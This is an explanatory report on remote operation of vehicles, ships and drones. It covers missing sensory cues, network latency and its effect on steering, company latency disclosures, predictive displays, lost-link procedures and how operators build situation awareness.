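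ABB compared a zoom camera with human eyesight on a stationary ship near Helsinki, on a clear morning with two boats as targets. It calculated that a person could detect the smaller boat, 7 m long, at 5.2 km, and the camera still showed it at 6.8 km. But the camera's field of view was only 2.3 degrees, so it would need about 157 positions to cover the full circle. The test shows that a zoom camera can show a boat at a sufficient distance when pointed in the right direction, but a lookout also has to notice the boat in the first place.

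Schipper and Hijdra heard a similar argument from experts who said that an operator could simply switch to radar if the cameras failed, as crews do in fog. Schipper and Hijdra disagreed because the rules keep vessels without radar off the water in fog, whereas on a clear day small boats that are hard to detect on radar may be anywhere in the channel. They also want operators on shore to hear and give sound signals, but to use headphones for the ship's radio, because several people may be steering different ships in one room.

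The IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships in 2026, but the argument over Rule 5 continues because the code is non-mandatory and, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, supplements existing instruments.

### Putting the senses back

Sound is easier to restore than motion or touch. A good stereo stream needs about 128 kilobits a second, roughly 3% of the 4-megabit minimum for high-resolution video. Sound can also help operators judge speed. In 2008 Mark Horswill and Annaliese Plooy showed people pairs of driving videos and turned down the car noise in some of them by 5 decibels. People judged the quieter drives to be slower. An operator who hears nothing might drive too fast without meaning to, unless they keep checking the speedometer.

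Motion is much harder to reproduce. A chair would need more space than a room provides to reproduce seven seconds of braking, so engineers tilt it and let gravity imitate part of the force. To imitate braking at 2 m/s², the chair has to tip forward by about 12 degrees. People start to notice the rotation at around 3 degrees a second, so the tilt takes about 4 seconds. During that time, the platform would have to slide about 10 m to supply the rest of the force. Most platforms can move only a metre or so, so the operator feels a jolt at the start and then a weakened version of the remaining braking.

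Even so, experiments in driving simulators have found effects:

- **Holding a course.** In 1975 Richard McLane and Walter Wierwille tested 48 students in a simulator that could roll, turn and move sideways. The more of these movements it reproduced, the less the students strayed from their course.
- **Speed in bends.** Drivers normally accept less sideways force in bends as their speed rises. In 2001 Gilles Reymond and colleagues found that this caution weakened when they switched a simulator's motion off. They thought the drivers were underestimating their speed.
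- **Steering a truck.** In 2018 Barys Shyrokau and colleagues tested 32 people, including 12 truck drivers, with motion on and off. People took bends wider with motion on, but the researchers concluded that testing the feel of the steering around the straight-ahead position did not require a moving platform.

The truck experiment also compared steering that imitated a real truck's slack and uneven response with steering that responded in direct proportion to the driver's input. The proportional steering was less realistic, but it took less effort and gave better lane keeping, so a remote station does not have to copy the vehicle's faults.

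A remote driving station has to create the resistance that the operator feels in the steering wheel. In a car, the front tyres push the wheel back towards the centre, and this push weakens on ice. The station can reproduce the force measured in the car, but the measurement arrives late over the network, so the wheel may push against a correction the operator has already made. Alternatively, a computer at the station can calculate the force immediately from a model of the car. This feels better, but if the model is based on a dry road, the wheel will feel normal even when the car is on ice.

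Drone researchers have used touch more simply, as an alert. In 2000 Heath Ruff and colleagues at the US Air Force's research laboratory made the joystick jerk when a simulated drone met turbulence. Operators rated their own situation awareness higher with this alert, but self-ratings are weaker evidence than better landings would be.

A 2012 analysis by Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled about two dozen experiments on training in flight simulators. Motion helped beginners most when they were learning to counter external disturbances, such as gusts. It helped experienced pilots less when they were practising manoeuvres they had started themselves. If the same holds for remote operation, motion would help someone steering a ship through waves more than someone inching a robotaxi around a parked van. None of these experiments involved operating a real vehicle over a network, so the size of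 any benefit there is uncertain.

### Telepresence and motion sickness

Telepresence is the feeling of being where the remote machine is. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, popularised the word in 1980, and many designers still aim to create that feeling. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology has built a ship-control workstation with spatial sound and touch feedback. Ole Andreas Alsos, who works at the university, says in Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* that remote operation is about "creating presence" as well as transmitting information.

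There is little evidence that presence itself improves performance, and the headset studies in the previous section had mixed results. One likely reason is that presence and useful information often occur together but are different things. For example, a recorded engine rumble would make the operator feel more present without giving any information about the car. A beep at the speed limit would be informative but add no sense of presence, and it is probably the better purchase when money is short.

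Stronger presence can also make people ill. When a remote driver turns a corner, they see themselves swinging round, but their inner ear detects no turn because their chair is still. The usual explanation is that this conflict causes the nausea. The brain also predicts what a turn of the wheel should feel like, but the driver doesn't feel that motion. In an ordinary car, drivers suffer less than passengers because they know what is about to happen, but in remote driving, a delay between the wheel and the picture takes away some of that advantage.

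A wide picture that fills the operator's vision makes speed easier to judge, but it also strengthens the illusion of moving, which makes sickness more likely. A motion platform can reduce the conflict between the motion the operator sees and feels if its movements match the picture, but can worsen it if they come late.

On a ship, the camera rolls with the hull, so a motionless remote operator sees the horizon rock. Software can level the picture, but this removes one of the operator's few remaining signs of how heavily the ship is rolling. A levelled picture with a separate roll indicator would be a reasonable compromise. Operators who only answer questions from stopped robotaxis see little moving video, so they should have much less motion sickness.

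### Whether distance encourages risk

Some people worry that operators take more risks because a crash cannot hurt them. Remote drivers have said that the work can feel like a game. In 2010 Philip Alston, then a United Nations investigator, warned that drone crews might develop a "PlayStation mentality" towards killing. The participant in the MUNIN trial who felt no urgency seems to fit the same pattern.

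Missing cues can make drivers look reckless. In a study by Reymond and colleagues, drivers in a simulator cornered harder at high speed when its motion was turned off. They were equally safe with the motion on or off, so the change came from the missing motion. A company that saw its remote drivers cornering like this might send them on a course about responsibility when they needed a better sense of speed.

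Simulators offer a rough test of whether safety from injury makes drivers reckless, since nobody can get hurt in one. If it reliably did, people should drive faster in a simulator than in a real car. Jan Törnros found this in a 1998 study of driving in a road tunnel, but in 2002 Stuart Godley and colleagues compared 24 people in a real car with 20 in a simulator and found that people generally drove faster in the real car. Simulator drivers also cannot injure anyone else, however, so these results are weak evidence of how someone would remotely drive a real car among real pedestrians.

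Drone pilots' health records provide some evidence that working through a screen does not shield people from what they do or make them indifferent to it. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After they adjusted for differences such as age and earlier mental health problems, the two groups had similar rates of mental health diagnoses. The researchers did not measure how carefully anyone flew.

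Taking more risk can also be the right decision. A commander may sensibly send a drone into a storm that would be too dangerous for a crew. The same willingness to take risks would be wrong for a robotaxi carrying a passenger or any vehicle near pedestrians.

The claim that distance makes remote operators less careful is plausible but unproven. There is better evidence that they misjudge speed. A fair test would have the same operators drive the same vehicle remotely with and without sound and motion, and with and without a passenger. If they slowed down when sound and motion were restored, the lack of those cues had made them drive too fast, whereas slowing down only with a passenger aboard would give some support to the claim about distance.

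## Delayed pictures and lost connections

The picture on an operator's screen is always slightly old, and the vehicle has moved farther by the time a command reaches it. Engineers measure this delay in two parts. Glass-to-glass latency is the time from an event in front of the camera to its appearance on the operator's monitor. Motion-to-motion latency is the time from a turn of the operator's steering wheel to the matching movement in the vehicle. Their sum, end-to-end latency, covers the round trip except for the operator's reaction time.

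### Where the time goes

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delays in both the steering command and the returning video, using a research car in a Luxembourg car park. They put motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and the car's, and synchronised the clocks by GPS. When the car's wheel began to turn, a small light came on in front of the camera, and a sensor detected when it appeared on the operator's monitor. Over a commercial 5G network, the total delay from the operator turning the wheel to the light appearing on the monitor averaged 499 milliseconds.

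| Part of the loop | Delay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the image and passes it on | 120 ms | What remained after subtraction |
| Car's computer prepares the image | 39 ms | Frame interval plus timed processing |
| Network to the operator | 15 ms | Image size and data rate |
| Station's computer prepares the image | 11 ms | Timed |
| Monitor shows the next frame | 8 ms | Average for a 60 Hz screen |
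| Operator's wheel reports its position | 5 ms | Estimated from data traffic |
| Both computers process the command | 20 ms | 10 ms cycle at each end |
| Network to the car | 10 ms | Timed |
| Car's steering responds | 270 ms | What remained after subtraction |

The network accounts for only about 25 of the 499 milliseconds, which helps explain why switching from 4G to 5G cut the median by just 18 milliseconds. The camera and the steering account for nearly 400. Provost and colleagues could not time those two directly, so that total also includes any errors in the other rows.

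The test placed light demands on the network. The operator's station was in a nearby building, and the video stream used about 1.4 megabits a second, roughly a third of the minimum that Lu and colleagues give for high-resolution video. However, the car was stationary, which makes the tyres harder to turn, so the steering might respond faster when the car is moving.

In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested a car from the same university. To measure the video delay, they filmed a running clock next to its image on the operator's screen, a method accurate to about 50 milliseconds. The delay from camera to screen (glass-to-glass latency) averaged 202 milliseconds, with peaks above 300. A command and the car's acknowledgement together took only 47 milliseconds, but the steering sometimes lagged by up to 750. They considered the system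 safe only below 20 km/h.

The most recent of these field tests took place in the Modena Automotive Smart Area (MASA), a part of the Italian city with radio units along its streets. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) drove laps there at about 30 km/h while sending video simultaneously over ordinary 5G and ITS-G5, a short-range radio standard for communication between vehicles and roadside units. In the laboratory, they measured a glass-to-glass latency of 150 to 160 milliseconds for the camera, video processing and screen. They put the network's share at 2 to 3 milliseconds for ITS-G5 and 18 to 20 for 5G.

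The delays add up to 152 to 180 milliseconds, above the usual end-to-end target of 100 to 150 milliseconds that Cauchi and colleagues cite. Their conclusion that this meets the requirements of remote driving is therefore generous. They also did not measure the command path or the car's response. If the car responded as slowly as the one in Luxembourg, the full loop would take more than 450 milliseconds. The laboratory test used a different video format from the drives, so the measured delay may not apply exactly to the video sent from the street.

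### How delay turns into weaving

The distance a vehicle covers before the operator sees an event is its speed multiplied by the delay:

distance = speed × delay

If video reaches the operator 300 milliseconds late, a car moving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) has travelled 4.2 m since the camera captured the picture. A parked van that looks 10 m ahead on the screen is therefore less than 6 m away.

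The operator then has to react, which took 578 milliseconds in Hoffmann and colleagues' rolling-ball experiment, even with the best video. Adding this to the Luxembourg loop gives almost 1.1 seconds before the car starts to respond, during which it travels 15 m at 50 km/h. This assumes that the brakes are as slow as the steering, which they may not be. A driver in the car also needs time to react, but sees the ball without delay.

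For steering, the delay also matters in relation to how quickly the driver makes corrections. Keeping a car in its lane involves small swings of the wheel to the left and right. Engineers describe the pace of these swings as a frequency in radians per second, where a full swing from left to right and back is 2π radians, or 360 degrees. The lag that a delay adds to each swing is:

phase lag = frequency × delay

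At 2 radians per second, a full cycle takes about three seconds. A 300-millisecond delay adds a lag of 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees, so each correction comes about a tenth of a cycle late.

Suppose the car drifts to the left. The operator steers right, but the delayed picture still shows the car drifting, so they steer further right. By the time the picture shows the car in the middle of the lane, the car has already crossed the middle with its wheels still turned right. The operator then steers left, again too late and too much. If the delay is short, each swing is smaller than the last and the car settles, but if it is long, the swings stay the same size or grow, and the car weaves.

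A simple model that the engineer Duane McRuer developed in the 1960s gives a rough estimate of the limit. In this model, the driver and vehicle together lag by 90 degrees even without any delay, and the swings start to grow once the total lag passes 180 degrees, which leaves 90 for all the delays combined. If the driver's own delay is 0.3 seconds, it adds 34 degrees at 2 radians per second. A link with a 300-millisecond loop adds another 34 and leaves a margin of 21. The 500-millisecond loop from Luxembourg adds 57, slightly more than what remains after the driver's delay.

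An operator can avoid this by correcting more slowly. At 1 radian per second, the same delays use up only half as many degrees. But the car then drifts further before the operator brings it back, so it needs a wider lane or a lower speed. The model is too strict for familiar roads, where drivers look ahead and start to steer before the bend. It fits better when a gust or a pothole pushes the car aside without warning. A driver on board would feel that push immediately, while an operator at a motionless desk has to wait to see it on the screen.

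### Experiments with delay

Sheridan and Ferrell's work on remote arms, which led to the idea of supervisory control, began with an experiment on delay published in 1963. People used a simple remote arm to pick up and move objects while the researchers delayed the signal by between one and about three seconds. The participants adopted a "move and wait" strategy, in which they made a small movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one. They could still do the task accurately, but each pause added time. With a 2.5-second delay, ten such movements take about 25 seconds longer than they would without the delay.

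According to Graf's review of this research, when the delay exceeds about a second, people start to make one movement at a time and wait to see the result. This works when the object stays where it is. A stuck car can creep forward this way, but a driver in moving traffic cannot stop after every turn of the wheel. In the letters to Markey filed with Interiano's, Tesla wrote that direct remote control is limited to 10 mph and must start from a standstill after the connection has been checked. Waymo described a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but has never used it outside training. During a half-second delay, a car travels 2.2 m at 10 mph and 45 cm at 2 mph.

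With shorter delays, people tend to carry on without pausing and make more mistakes. In an experiment by Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware, which Graf cites, people pointed at targets with a computer mouse, and a lag of 225 milliseconds raised their error rate by 214% and their movement time by 64%. Because the task was pointing, these percentages are weak evidence of how much worse someone would drive.

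*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports an experiment closer to driving, in which people steered a mobile robot under six levels of delay. Their speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The published statistics imply only ten participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect at shorter delays.

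In 2019 Stefan Neumeier and colleagues tested 28 people in a driving simulator and found that they drove worse with a latency of about 300 milliseconds. They also became less confident in remote driving during the study. Latency also impairs software that steers by camera. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) concludes that automated lane keeping does not worsen in simple proportion to the delay.

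*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 cases on the streets of Las Vegas in which a safety driver on board had to step in because of the remote driver's performance. It lists latency and the lack of physical feedback among the problems that developers need to fix.

Researchers have proposed very different limits on delay. Provost and colleagues cite one source for a maximum of 170 milliseconds and another, a 2002 study of multiplayer computer games, in which performance began to suffer at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable at 500. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks, since a delay that is harmless when driving slowly around a van may be dangerous in a fast bend. Writers also often leave it unclear whether they mean the delay in the picture alone or in the whole control loop. A speed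 limit that falls as the measured delay rises would make more sense than a single maximum delay for all remote driving.

### Steady and variable delay

Delay varies because a phone network shares its capacity among many users, and because buildings weaken the signal as a vehicle passes them. An operator can compensate for a steady delay by steering a little early, but cannot tell how early to steer if the delay keeps changing.

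A changing delay also distorts the speed of the scene:

apparent speed = real speed × (1 − change in delay per second)

Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 50 km/h while the video delay grows from 200 to 400 milliseconds over one second. The video plays more slowly, so the car seems to be doing 40 km/h. When the delay shrinks back just as quickly, the car seems to be doing 60 km/h. An operator could respond by braking or accelerating although nothing had changed on the road. If the picture freezes and then jumps, the operator has to work out how everything moved during the freeze.

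Graf cites research by Lane and colleagues in which smooth video with a long, fixed delay did less harm than video with a shorter but variable delay. But Neumeier and colleagues found that variable delay did not necessarily make people drive worse. The effect probably depends on how large and how fast the changes are. Operators may not notice a slow drift between 200 and 250 milliseconds, but they will notice a sudden freeze at a junction.

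Engineers can make the delay steady by holding early frames back, so that every frame appears the same length of time after it was captured. But this raises the average delay, because the fixed delay has to be long enough for slow frames to arrive. In Testouri and colleagues' test, a steady delay of 300 milliseconds would have added almost 100 milliseconds to the average, and the slowest frames would still have arrived too late.

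### What the companies told the Senate

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case latency. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by his office, compiles the figures from their letters and later correspondence.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, centres in the US | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
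| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms to the vehicle | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

These figures may not be comparable, because a one-way figure could start when light reaches the camera or only when the data leaves the vehicle. Waymo's figures cover only transmission, yet 150 milliseconds is about ten times the network delay in Luxembourg. Distance explains little of the difference, because light travels about 200 km per millisecond through glass fibre and so covers 1,000 miles in about 8 milliseconds. Some of Waymo's 150 milliseconds may be video processing, or time spent in relays and queues.

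Waymo uses the same numbers to argue that distance matters much less than the route through the network, since its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. This is fair within the United States, but the Philippines are roughly 12,000 km from Arizona, so a signal takes at least 60 milliseconds each way even over a straight cable. Markey's office is therefore right that operators there work with older pictures.

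Motional was the only company with separate figures for the two directions, 300 milliseconds to the operator and 80 to the vehicle. The delay to the operator is probably longer because that link carries video, which is far larger than a command. Doubling the 80 milliseconds to estimate the round trip would give 160 instead of 380.

Waymo's figures are also medians, so half of all transmissions take longer. Its comparison of the connection to the blink of an eye describes only the typical delay. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual latency. None of the published figures show how often such delays occur or how long they last, which would help in assessing safety.

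### Whether advice tolerates delay

Markey's office argues that danger can arise on the road within tenths of a second, so an operator who sees a delayed picture might give wrong advice. It also concedes that no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond limit it quotes comes from Neumeier and colleagues' simulator experiment and concerns remote driving rather than remote assistance.

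The companies reply that their operators only advise. In its letter, Zoox wrote that even if an operator's video or audio is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time, because the car brakes and swerves on its own.

The companies have the better argument about collisions. Waymo's operators take seconds to answer. A pedestrian can walk 7 m if an answer takes five seconds, and another 28 cm in the additional 200 milliseconds for a round trip to the Philippines. So the car has to check the street again before it moves, however fast the link is.

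The argument is weaker when the advice concerns something the software cannot judge. Suppose a police officer waves a robotaxi through a junction, and the operator tells it to go. If the officer raises a hand two seconds later, the advice is now wrong, but the sensors may still find the lane clear. A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it incorrect information, so the onboard check does not catch every mistake. Markey's office asks whether latency played a part in that incident but offers no evidence that it did.

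An expiry time on commands would reduce this risk. May Mobility wrote that its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands, and it lists this among its security measures. To guard against outdated advice, the clock would have to start when the camera captured the picture the operator relied on. If it started when the operator pressed send, it would not count the seconds they spent thinking.

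The companies' reply does not apply to Tesla's direct control, in which the operator steers and brakes. In that mode, the low speed limit provides most of the protection.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display estimates where the vehicle is now and shows this position on the delayed video, often as an outline on the road ahead. The computer at the station already has the operator's commands, so it can calculate their effect before the video shows it. *Towards Real-Time Generation of Delay-Compensated Video Feeds for Outdoor Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2024) mentions a simpler method, which slides and zooms the delayed picture to imitate the vehicle's movement and has worked well in driving tests.

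Both methods are good at predicting how the operator's own vehicle will move. They are much less useful for predicting the movement of a cyclist who has just decided to turn, because nothing in the old picture or the operator's commands shows that decision.

Software that generates video could in principle predict the entire scene. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested five publicly available models on simulated drives through a town. Each model took between 10 and 31 seconds on a powerful graphics card to produce the next eight frames, which cover about half a second of driving. That is 20 to 60 times too slow for live use. The fastest model was among the least accurate, and at low resolution its pictures seemed to drift towards a generic scene. In the most accurate family, the smaller model performed better than the larger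 one.

Khalil and Kwon did not adapt the models to driving or optimise them for speed, so developers could probably close much of this gap. They also did not test whether the models work better than repeating the last frame, or whether they help people drive. A faster model could still wrongly predict what other people do. It might show a child waiting at the kerb when the child has already stepped into the road, and the operator could not tell this picture from real video.

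### The projected stopping corridor

A related aid shows the operator where the vehicle would stop if the connection failed. Graf calls an earlier version by Chen the Free Corridor. It is a strip drawn on the road ahead, and if the link breaks, the vehicle brakes automatically and stays within the strip. The operator's job is to keep the strip clear of obstacles. Its length is:

corridor length = speed × (link delays + reaction time + brake delay) + braking distance

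Graf allows 1.55 seconds for the delays and the reaction. If the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², the corridor is about 8 m long at 15 km/h and 41 m at 50 km/h. An operator in city traffic would rarely have 41 m of free road, so they would have to slow down until the corridor was no longer than the free road ahead.

Graf's own version, the Predictive Corridor, adds the vehicle's predicted present position to the strip. In a simulator with a constant 400-millisecond loop delay, 32 people changed lanes between cones and made emergency stops at up to 15 km/h. With the corridor, they hit 0.74 fewer cones per attempt, out of about six, and rated their workload 22.5% lower. They also stopped about half a metre further from the line, which Graf considers a safety benefit.

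The gains are modest, and the difference in cones is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that the corridor could not make things worse. The cones also stood still, whereas a pedestrian may have entered a strip that was free in the last picture by the time the vehicle brakes. The vehicle therefore still needs sensors and software that can stop it sooner.

### Adaptive video and several networks

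Nuro wrote that its system adapts to network conditions and keeps the total delay to "just a few hundred milliseconds". A vehicle can adapt to a weak connection by sending fewer frames or compressing them more. This keeps unsent video from building up, but the picture loses detail. In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, the worst video delayed braking by 361 milliseconds. If a system saved 100 milliseconds on the link by making the picture that poor, the operator would brake later overall. Engineers should therefore test delay and picture quality together, and lower the vehicle's speed when they cannot keep both within limits.

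Sending video over a second network also helps, because the operator can see whichever copy arrives. In Modena, a vehicle sent every video packet over both 5G and ITS-G5. The ITS-G5 copy arrived first in 96.7% of comparisons, but ITS-G5 failed abruptly where buildings blocked the line of sight to the roadside units. 5G covered the whole route, but the connection had short gaps, and packet delivery fell to around 90% in some narrow streets and at complex junctions.

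If two networks carried the same data and each lost 10% of its packets independently, the operator would miss only 1%. But the same building can block both signals, and two phone companies may share a mast or a power supply, so a second SIM card does not always provide an independent route. Roadside units avoid some of these shared weaknesses, but a city has to build and maintain them, so they make more sense at a few difficult junctions than on every street.

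### When the link breaks

Engineers call a break in the connection between operator and vehicle a lost link. At first, a late message can't be distinguished from a lost link, so the vehicle needs a time limit after which it treats the link as lost. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 m during a limit of half a second and 28 m during one of two seconds. If the limit is too short, the car brakes at every brief network delay and may surprise the driver behind, but if it is too long, a remotely driven car keeps following an old command with nobody in control.

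A vehicle that drives itself has more options when the connection is delayed or lost. Waymo wrote that its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and that its operators have instructions to escalate if latency becomes significant. Motional's cars seek or keep a safe position and come to a controlled stop. Aurora wrote that if an operator does not respond for any reason, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

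Markey's office points out that these plans assume the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without help. The objection is reasonable because a car often needs advice when its usual options have run out. If it is stuck between roadworks and a lorry, a lost link may leave it blocking the lane until someone retrieves it. Staying put is safer than driving on blindly, but it could hold up an ambulance. An event such as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 can also leave many cars needing help at once.

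An aeroplane cannot pull over as a car can, so a large military drone that loses its link normally follows a route that the crew loaded beforehand, often to a place where it can circle while they try to reconnect. Air traffic controllers need to know this route so that they can keep other aircraft away. Many small drones instead climb to a set height, fly back to where they took off, and land.

Plans for a lost connection can fail. In 2009, the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan because its crew had lost control of it and it was heading for the border. The following year, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. A software fault had prevented it from following its lost-link procedure, and the crew regained control only after they restored the connection.

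Satellite links cause a delay even when they are working. A signal takes about 240 milliseconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so a picture and the operator's command in response spend almost half a second in transit. This is one reason the US Air Force has long used a separate crew near the runway, with a direct radio link, for take-off and landing, when small errors matter most.

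### Jamming in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drone links. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can no longer pick out its operator's commands or the operator loses the video. Jammers can also block satellite navigation signals, and a drone without them may not find its way home. A lost-link plan that works well after an accidental failure may therefore be useless when an opponent is jamming the drone.

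One response is to have the operator choose a target while the video still works, then let the drone's software follow it with the camera for the last part of the flight. The attack can then continue even if the link is jammed, but the operator can no longer stop it if the software loses the target behind a tree and picks up another vehicle, or if civilians arrive.

The other response is to replace the radio link with a cable. Both sides fly drones that unwind a thin glass fibre, often over many kilometres, that carries video and commands. Radio jammers do not affect the fibre, so the operator keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the last moment. However, the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. Trailing a cable through city traffic would also be impractical for a robotaxi.

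## How an operator builds an understanding of the scene

Suppose an operator with a good connection and a sharp picture is switched to a robotaxi that stopped a few seconds ago. It is dusk, and half a dozen people are standing in the narrow street ahead. The operator was just helping a different car in another part of town and knows nothing about what happened here in the past minute.

Operators first work out where the car is, which lane it is in, where it was heading and which way each camera points. A mistake at this stage can undermine all their later decisions. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned the robot's camera to the left for a closer look and forgot to turn it back. He then drove the robot into the crowd because he thought the camera faced forwards. A robotaxi's cameras do not usually turn, but an operator could make a similar error by mistaking a side view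 for the front one.

Then the operator needs to work out why the car stopped. The people in the road are the most striking thing on the screen, but the car may have stopped for something else, such as a barrier further on or a faulty sensor. An operator who decides too early that the people are the cause may wait for them to leave and then find that the car still does not move.

The people's intentions matter too. People chatting as they cross will probably make room when the car creeps forward, but creeping towards people standing around somebody who has fallen would be dangerous. The two groups can look alike from behind, though seeing someone kneeling or waving at the traffic would help the operator tell them apart. If somebody has fallen, the operator can predict that an ambulance may soon need the space where the car is standing, so it would be better to back away than to wait. These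 steps overlap, since an operator who guesses that somebody has fallen will look at the picture again to find them.

Someone who had been driving the car might have seen the fall, and would know how closely the car behind had been following. They would also have noticed earlier changes in the scene. To an operator who has just connected, a car that pulled in ten seconds ago and may pull out again looks the same as one that has been there all day. But the remote operator can look in several directions at once and rewind the video, and the car is standing still while they think.

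### Whether dropping in needs a new theory

*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that existing theories of situation awareness overlook the difficulties of an operator who "drops in" on a vehicle. Endsley, who developed her theory with military pilots, described awareness as building up over a mission, with feedback from a person's immediate surroundings. An operator who joins a stopped car has missed the earlier part of the trip and is in an office, away from the car. Mutzenich and colleagues also doubt that people work through Endsley's three levels in order. They call the third level "prediction" instead of "projection" because drivers guess what others will do rather than calculate it from instruments.

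In a study of what people take from a driving video, ten British drivers watched eight clips of motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. After each clip, they said aloud what was happening and what would happen next. About 30% of what they mentioned about the present concerned the road, and 21% concerned the position and movement of their own car. They often mixed the two questions, for instance by describing a bend and adding that they would slow down for it. Some also described things the clips had not shown. One said they had indicated before passing a vehicle, another mentioned a second roundabout, and a third reported that a car had flashed its lights.

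The results are useful for deciding what to teach operators, but they do not directly test the argument that people who "drop in" understand a scene differently from people who were there all along. The clips showed ordinary drives, not stopped vehicles in need of help, and the participants imagined that they were the driver. There was also no comparison group who had driven the route, so the study cannot show such a difference.

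Endsley's model also covers more of the case than the criticism suggests. It separates situation awareness, the knowledge a person has at a given moment, from situation assessment, the process of acquiring that knowledge. An operator who starts with no knowledge of the scene has a harder assessment to make but needs to end up with the same kind of knowledge. The model also gives a large role to schemas, general patterns in memory that let people recognise a type of scene from a few cues and fill in the rest. Schemas explain how an experienced operator can make sense of roadworks quickly, and why someone might remember indicating when they had seen no sign of it.

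The model also does not require people to move through its levels in strict order. Endsley notes that people often use a prediction to decide where to look next. Researchers have long applied the model to air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft from the ground and take over flights already in progress at each shift change.

The model lacks detail that a control room needs. It does not specify how much awareness an operator must have before answering, or how long the operator may go on confusing the previous vehicle's scene with the next one. As well as the scene, a remote operator has to keep track of how old the video is and which sensors are working. Mutzenich and colleagues conclude that researchers should apply the existing theories more sensitively to remote operation. That seems about right, and it does not call for a new theory.

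### How long it takes

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) were concerned with drivers of automated cars, but their experiment resembles a remote operator joining a drive partway through. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from a car doing about 100 km/h with four or six other cars around it. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster or at the same speed.

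Participants' counts of the cars did not improve significantly beyond 7 seconds of viewing, and their estimates of the cars' positions did not improve significantly beyond 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

Participants took so long to judge speed partly because every other car was travelling within 2.5 metres a second of their own speed. If a car 50 m ahead is slower by 1.25 metres a second, its image grows by only 8% in 3 seconds, though it doubles in 20. The image of a car approaching a stopped robotaxi at 50 km/h from the same distance grows by 38% in one second. An operator helping a stopped car in town should therefore need much less than 20 seconds to notice which vehicles are closing in. Someone who takes over a moving truck on a motorway would face conditions closer to those in the experiment.

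For other reasons, the times are probably too short. The participants were young people at an engineering university who knew what they would have to reproduce. The cars they watched never braked or changed lanes, and the participants did not have to work out why anything was happening.

Experiments with people who take back control from the driver's seat give times of a similar order. In the simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, people either drove throughout or resumed driving 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Those who resumed driving needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate the hazard as well as those who drove throughout. Takeover times also vary widely between people. According to the trade publication EE World, drivers in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when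 nothing was urgent, so a system that allowed only the average time would give many of them too little time to prepare.

An operator is still building an understanding of the scene after taking the wheel. In a conference paper on takeover requests, Schwarz cites evidence that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car. A remote driver who has just joined probably needs longer because, unlike someone in the car, they can't feel it moving or look out of the windows before taking over.

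Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator interventions in autonomous off-road driving*, studied something closer to remote assistance. In field trials in arid and wooded terrain, they timed how long operators took to understand a semi-autonomous vehicle's situation well enough to help. Later researchers quote times from these trials of about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for example because the ground was too bumpy, and 162 seconds when it requested help without giving a cause.

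In a city lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, about 5 would arrive behind a stopped car in 29 seconds and 27 in 162 seconds. The missing explanation may not account for the whole difference in time, because problems that the software could not identify were probably also harder for people to work out. A field trial cannot easily repeat the same problem with and without an explanation.

Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" from request to advice looks very fast next to these figures, probably because its software sends operators narrow questions. An operator can often tell which lane the cones close without knowing how fast the traffic behind is approaching. This works as long as the question really is narrow. An average response time does not measure whether the operators understood the scene or only the question.

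### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers can't observe awareness directly, so they infer it from answers, ratings, eye movements or results. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) reviews the methods that could suit remote driving.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) | Researchers freeze a simulation, blank the screen and ask factual questions | Unsuitable for public roads, and relies on memory |
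| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | Researchers ask questions while the operator carries on working | The questions add work and can direct attention |
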